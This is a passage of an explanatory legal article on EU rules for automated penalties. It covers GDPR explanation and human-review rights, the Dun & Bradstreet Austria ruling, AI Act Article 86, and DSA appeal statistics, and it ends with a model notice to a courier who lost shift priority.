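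If an organisation automates a penalty under the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A "dispute" button that opens a chatbot does not provide human intervention if the chatbot only repeats that three deliveries were late. A support agent who can read out the score but not change it is little better. The article does not describe the reviewer, but the criteria for meaningful human involvement are a sensible standard for this review too.

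To express a view, the courier must be able to give facts the software lacks. If the appeal form offers only "wrong time" and "wrong address", the courier can't explain that the restaurant was slow. In a preliminary finding against Meta, the European Commission objected that users could not add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies a breach and says it has changed its appeals tools to comply with the law.

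The law also sets deadlines for answering a person who contests a decision. Article 12(3) of the GDPR gives the organisation one month to report what it has done about a request, and up to two more months if the case is complex or there are many requests. The Platform Work Directive gives platforms two weeks.

The GDPR does not expressly require a separate notice with each automated penalty. Under Article 13(2)(f), the organisation must tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data, and under Article 15(1)(h) it must explain them on request. But couriers who don't know that software has moved them down the queue for shifts will not ask for an explanation, so the organisation should tell them when it imposes the penalty, even where no other law requires it.

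### What an explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. The leading judgment on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing EUR 10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to CK. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The court found that CK could not understand her score from what the agency had told her, including that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

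That ruling was final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. The city considered the agency's information sufficient, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the refusal before the Vienna administrative court, which asked an expert what information the agency should give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

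The Vienna court had reason to want a check, because the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay EUR 10 a month.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism worked and of the result in their case. The main purpose of this right is to let them use their rights under Article 22(3), because people can't effectively contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the Court, adds that the person must understand how the organisation used the data.

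The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not find the reason in either. The courier's platform would not comply by sending 14 pages of code, for example. An organisation can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is easy to give in the courier's case. With two late deliveries instead of three, the score would have been about 82.7, and the courier would have kept first choice of shifts. The courier would then know that successfully disputing one delivery would be enough, but not that the formula counts waiting time at restaurants as lateness, so the platform should explain that as well.

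The explanation must also cover the profiling actually carried out. The Court of Justice required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it had given CK and the result of the real profiling. A platform therefore cannot meet this duty by explaining a simplified score in its app if a different, hidden score determines the shifts. Another part of Article 15 gives people access to the data itself, so they can check whether the records are correct.

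### When the organisation claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet's objection is common, and SCHUFA had raised it too. The Court accepted that trade secrets and other people's personal data deserve protection, but the organisation may not decide alone what to withhold. It must give the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

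Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule because it settles the result before anyone has weighed the interests.

If the platform fears that publishing its fraud checks would help dishonest couriers avoid them, it could tell a suspended courier which trips looked suspicious and why, but withhold the exact thresholds. If the courier demands the thresholds, the platform has to submit them to the authority or court. Most couriers will not take the dispute that far, so what they learn depends largely on what the platform discloses voluntarily.

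### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right under Article 15(1)(h) applies mainly to solely automated decisions. If a dispatcher reads the file and then withholds the shifts, the courier may need another basis for an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act can provide one, because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a person took part. The deployer must clearly explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

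The right has several limits, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*:

- The system must be on the Annex III list, and systems for critical infrastructure do not count.
- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can provide exceptions.
- The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

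Article 86 does not help a courier penalised by a fixed formula or someone whose social media account a platform has closed, because neither system is on the list. Platform workers in the EU will usually rely on the right to an explanation in the Platform Work Directive instead. Article 86 is more useful to an ordinary employee whose manager issued a warning after reading an AI-generated performance score. It gives no right to have the warning reconsidered, so the employee has to use the explanation to challenge the warning through a grievance procedure or in court.

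BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the right to explanation. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, gives a less hopeful view of the right's practical effect, because the right covers only high-risk systems and is still overshadowed by the GDPR.

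The date from which the Article 86 right applies is also unclear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, under the Act's original timetable. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Article 86 itself. A deployer could argue that nobody can invoke the right until the high-risk rules apply. Anyone who wants to rely on it before December 2027 would need to check the amended Article 113.

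### Account suspensions under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, provides the best data on penalties and appeals. It requires platforms to tell users about each moderation decision and explain it in a "statement of reasons". In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion such statements from the previous 180 days, and 43 per cent of the decisions were fully automated. Most of these decisions affected single posts or products rather than whole accounts.

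Article 12 of the DSA also requires platforms to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. The text is in *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that part of the DSA.

Users can complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20. If the complaint shows that their conduct did not warrant the penalty, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. The platform must give reasons for its decision and tell the user that out-of-court dispute settlement is available. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means" (Article 20(6)).

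This may not mean that a person reads every complaint. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording seems to let staff supervise the process at a higher level. TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the platforms' official reports. At five minutes each, reviewing them all by hand would take about 1.28 million hours, or nearly 2,000 full-time posts if each provides 650 hours for complaints in half a year. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in its latest update, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today (2026).

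If a suspension falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, for example because it cuts off a trader's income, general supervision is not enough, since Article 22(3) gives each person a right to human intervention in their own case.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows what happened to accounts that Facebook closed in the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages are calculated from the report's figures.

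| | Account integrity | Fraud and deception | All grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 106,327,442 | 320,008 | 108,743,431 |
| Closed automatically | 97.4% | 83.5% | 96.9% |
| Complaints | 2,840,573 | 118,244 | 3,802,328 |
| Accounts restored after a complaint | 556,764 | 42,888 | 861,537 |
| Complaints as a share of closures | 2.7% | 37% | 3.5% |
| Restored accounts as a share of complaints | 19.6% | 36.3% | 22.7% |
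| Restored accounts as a share of closures | 0.5% | 13.4% | 0.8% |

Some complaints and restorations concern accounts that Facebook closed in an earlier period, so these shares are approximate. "Account integrity" probably includes many fake accounts, whose creators have little reason to complain. People accused of fraud complained far more often and succeeded more often. Facebook restored roughly one account for every seven or eight it closed for fraud, which an average across all grounds would not show.

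### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Users appealed 165 million platform decisions in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025, Maynard counts 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, and platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of them. The rates range from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN.

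People who know they broke the rules complain less often than people who think they did nothing wrong. Complaints therefore contain an unusually high share of errors, and the 39 per cent figure cannot be applied to all moderation decisions. For late 2025, TikTok said that later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights, yet Maynard's tally shows that it reversed 46.2 per cent of the decisions users complained about.

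Both figures can be true. Suppose a platform removes a million videos automatically and 24,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 2.4 per cent. If 11,500 of the affected users complain and win, and another 13,500 users complain about correct removals and lose, the platform reverses 46 per cent of the 25,000 removals complained about. The other 12,500 wrong removals remain in place because nobody complained about them.

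Conversely, a small number of reversals does not prove that automated decisions are accurate. Meta reports that Facebook and Instagram later restored 4.1 per cent of the content their software had acted on. It calls this an approximate indicator, because some restorations do not correct errors and some errors never lead to a restoration. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate was 5.9 per cent in Slovenian and 23.1 per cent in Italian. The software may make more mistakes in Italian, or Italian speakers may complain more readily; the rate is consistent with either explanation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a separate measure of mistakes, called enforcement precision.

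Figures on out-of-court disputes are even harder to interpret. In Maynard's tally, independent bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and 85.5 per cent went against the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72 per cent of them, the platform had not sent the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of cases. Default decisions may therefore explain much of the 85.5 per cent.

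Appeals Centre Europe decided almost all account suspension disputes by default, without reviewing the content. Users sent it more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but it could examine the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35 per cent of those. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, so a user who wins by default may still not get the account back.

One case the centre could examine came from a Romanian user whose account TikTok had suspended for hate speech. The centre found that the user's post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike against the account.

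### People who do not appeal

Michigan also re-examined fraud findings that people had not appealed, and so corrected wrong findings that appeals alone would have left in place. Only about 7 per cent of the roughly 67,700 findings had gone through appeals, and the state later reversed about 44,100 of the others.

The state's figures do not show why these people had not appealed. Some people never see the notice, and others cannot obtain old payslips or do not understand the accusation. A courier who depends on the platform may fear losing more work if they complain. Someone who loses EUR 10 may reasonably decide that an appeal is not worth an hour of paperwork, even if the same wrong deduction affects thousands of people.

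The DSA also allows platforms to suspend users from the complaint system if they often submit manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, almost all at YouTube. Platforms need some protection against spam, but a user who has sent several poorly explained complaints may have a justified one next time.

An appeal can therefore replace prior review only if most wrongly penalised people are likely to appeal and a successful appeal repairs most of their loss. A parking fine may meet these conditions if the notice includes the photograph and the driver can object online in a few minutes, but the courier's lost shifts do not. People who do not appeal depend on the organisation to recheck random samples of penalties and correct every case that a faulty rule affected.

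### Whether the penalty should wait for the appeal

Waiting for an appeal decision can cost more than the original mistake. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute. If the courier's appeal took that long, the courier would lose about EUR 836, at EUR 90 a week. Even a two-week wait would cost EUR 180. Facebook and Instagram are much faster, and took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from people whose content or accounts they had restricted. But that figure covers content and account complaints together, and users whose accounts Facebook has closed lose all access until it decides.

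Neither Article 22(3) of the GDPR nor the DSA's complaint rules automatically suspends a penalty during an appeal. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, however, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can demand that the organisation restrict the use of those data while it checks them. If the platform left out one disputed delivery, the courier would regain first choice of shifts during the check. But in the restaurant example the recorded time is correct, so the platform could object that the courier is disputing the fairness of the penalty rather than the accuracy of the data.

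Where the law lets the organisation choose whether a penalty takes effect during an appeal, the reasons for delaying it until after the review also apply. The organisation can delay collecting a fine. If an urgent risk requires a restriction to continue, a person should hear the appeal the same day.

Even if every courier appealed just to keep the good shifts for longer, they could delay the penalty but not escape it, as long as the platform answers within a week and the penalty runs for its full length after an unsuccessful appeal. If the platform misses its deadline, it should restore the courier's first choice of shifts until it answers.

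### A model notice for the lost shifts

The courier's loss of income justifies a review before the penalty, so in this invented example a dispatcher has already reviewed the case. The platform sends the notice on 1 March, a week before the penalty starts.

> From Monday 8 March to Sunday 4 April, you will choose your shifts after couriers with a reliability score of 80 or more. You can still take any free shift, and your pay per delivery stays the same, but you may get fewer evening shifts and earn less. Your score fell from 92 to 78 because the app recorded three late deliveries, on 17 February (12 minutes), 20 February (9 minutes) and 26 February (15 minutes). Each lowered your score by about 4.7 points. With two late deliveries, your score would be about 82.7 and you would keep first choice. The score compares the promised time with the delivery time and does not allow for delays at restaurants.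 Our software proposed this penalty. Marta Nowak, a dispatcher, checked the records on 1 March and made the decision. She could not see how long you waited at the restaurant on 17 February because the handover time is missing. If you disagree, you can call or write to Jonas Weber at [telephone number and email address]. He was not involved in this decision and can cancel it. You can tell him what happened and send any messages or photos. If you contact him by 7 March, you will keep first choice of shifts until he has decided. You can also contact him later. He will reply in writing within seven days, with reasons. If he takes longer, you will have first choice until he replies. Objecting will not lower your score or affect your work. You can ask us for a copy of your data and have mistakes corrected. You can also complain to [data protection authority] or go to court.

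From the notice, the courier can see which delivery to dispute and which missing fact would help. If the restaurant handed over the meal twenty minutes late on 17 February, the courier would have arrived on time without that delay, and one telephone call could be enough to get the penalty cancelled.

If software alone imposed the penalty, the platform must state this in the third paragraph and must not name a dispatcher who only clicked "approve".

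Before using the notice, the platform should show it to a few couriers, including some who are not fluent in its language, and ask them why the score fell and what they could do about it. If they can't answer, the platform should rewrite the notice, even if its lawyers have approved it.
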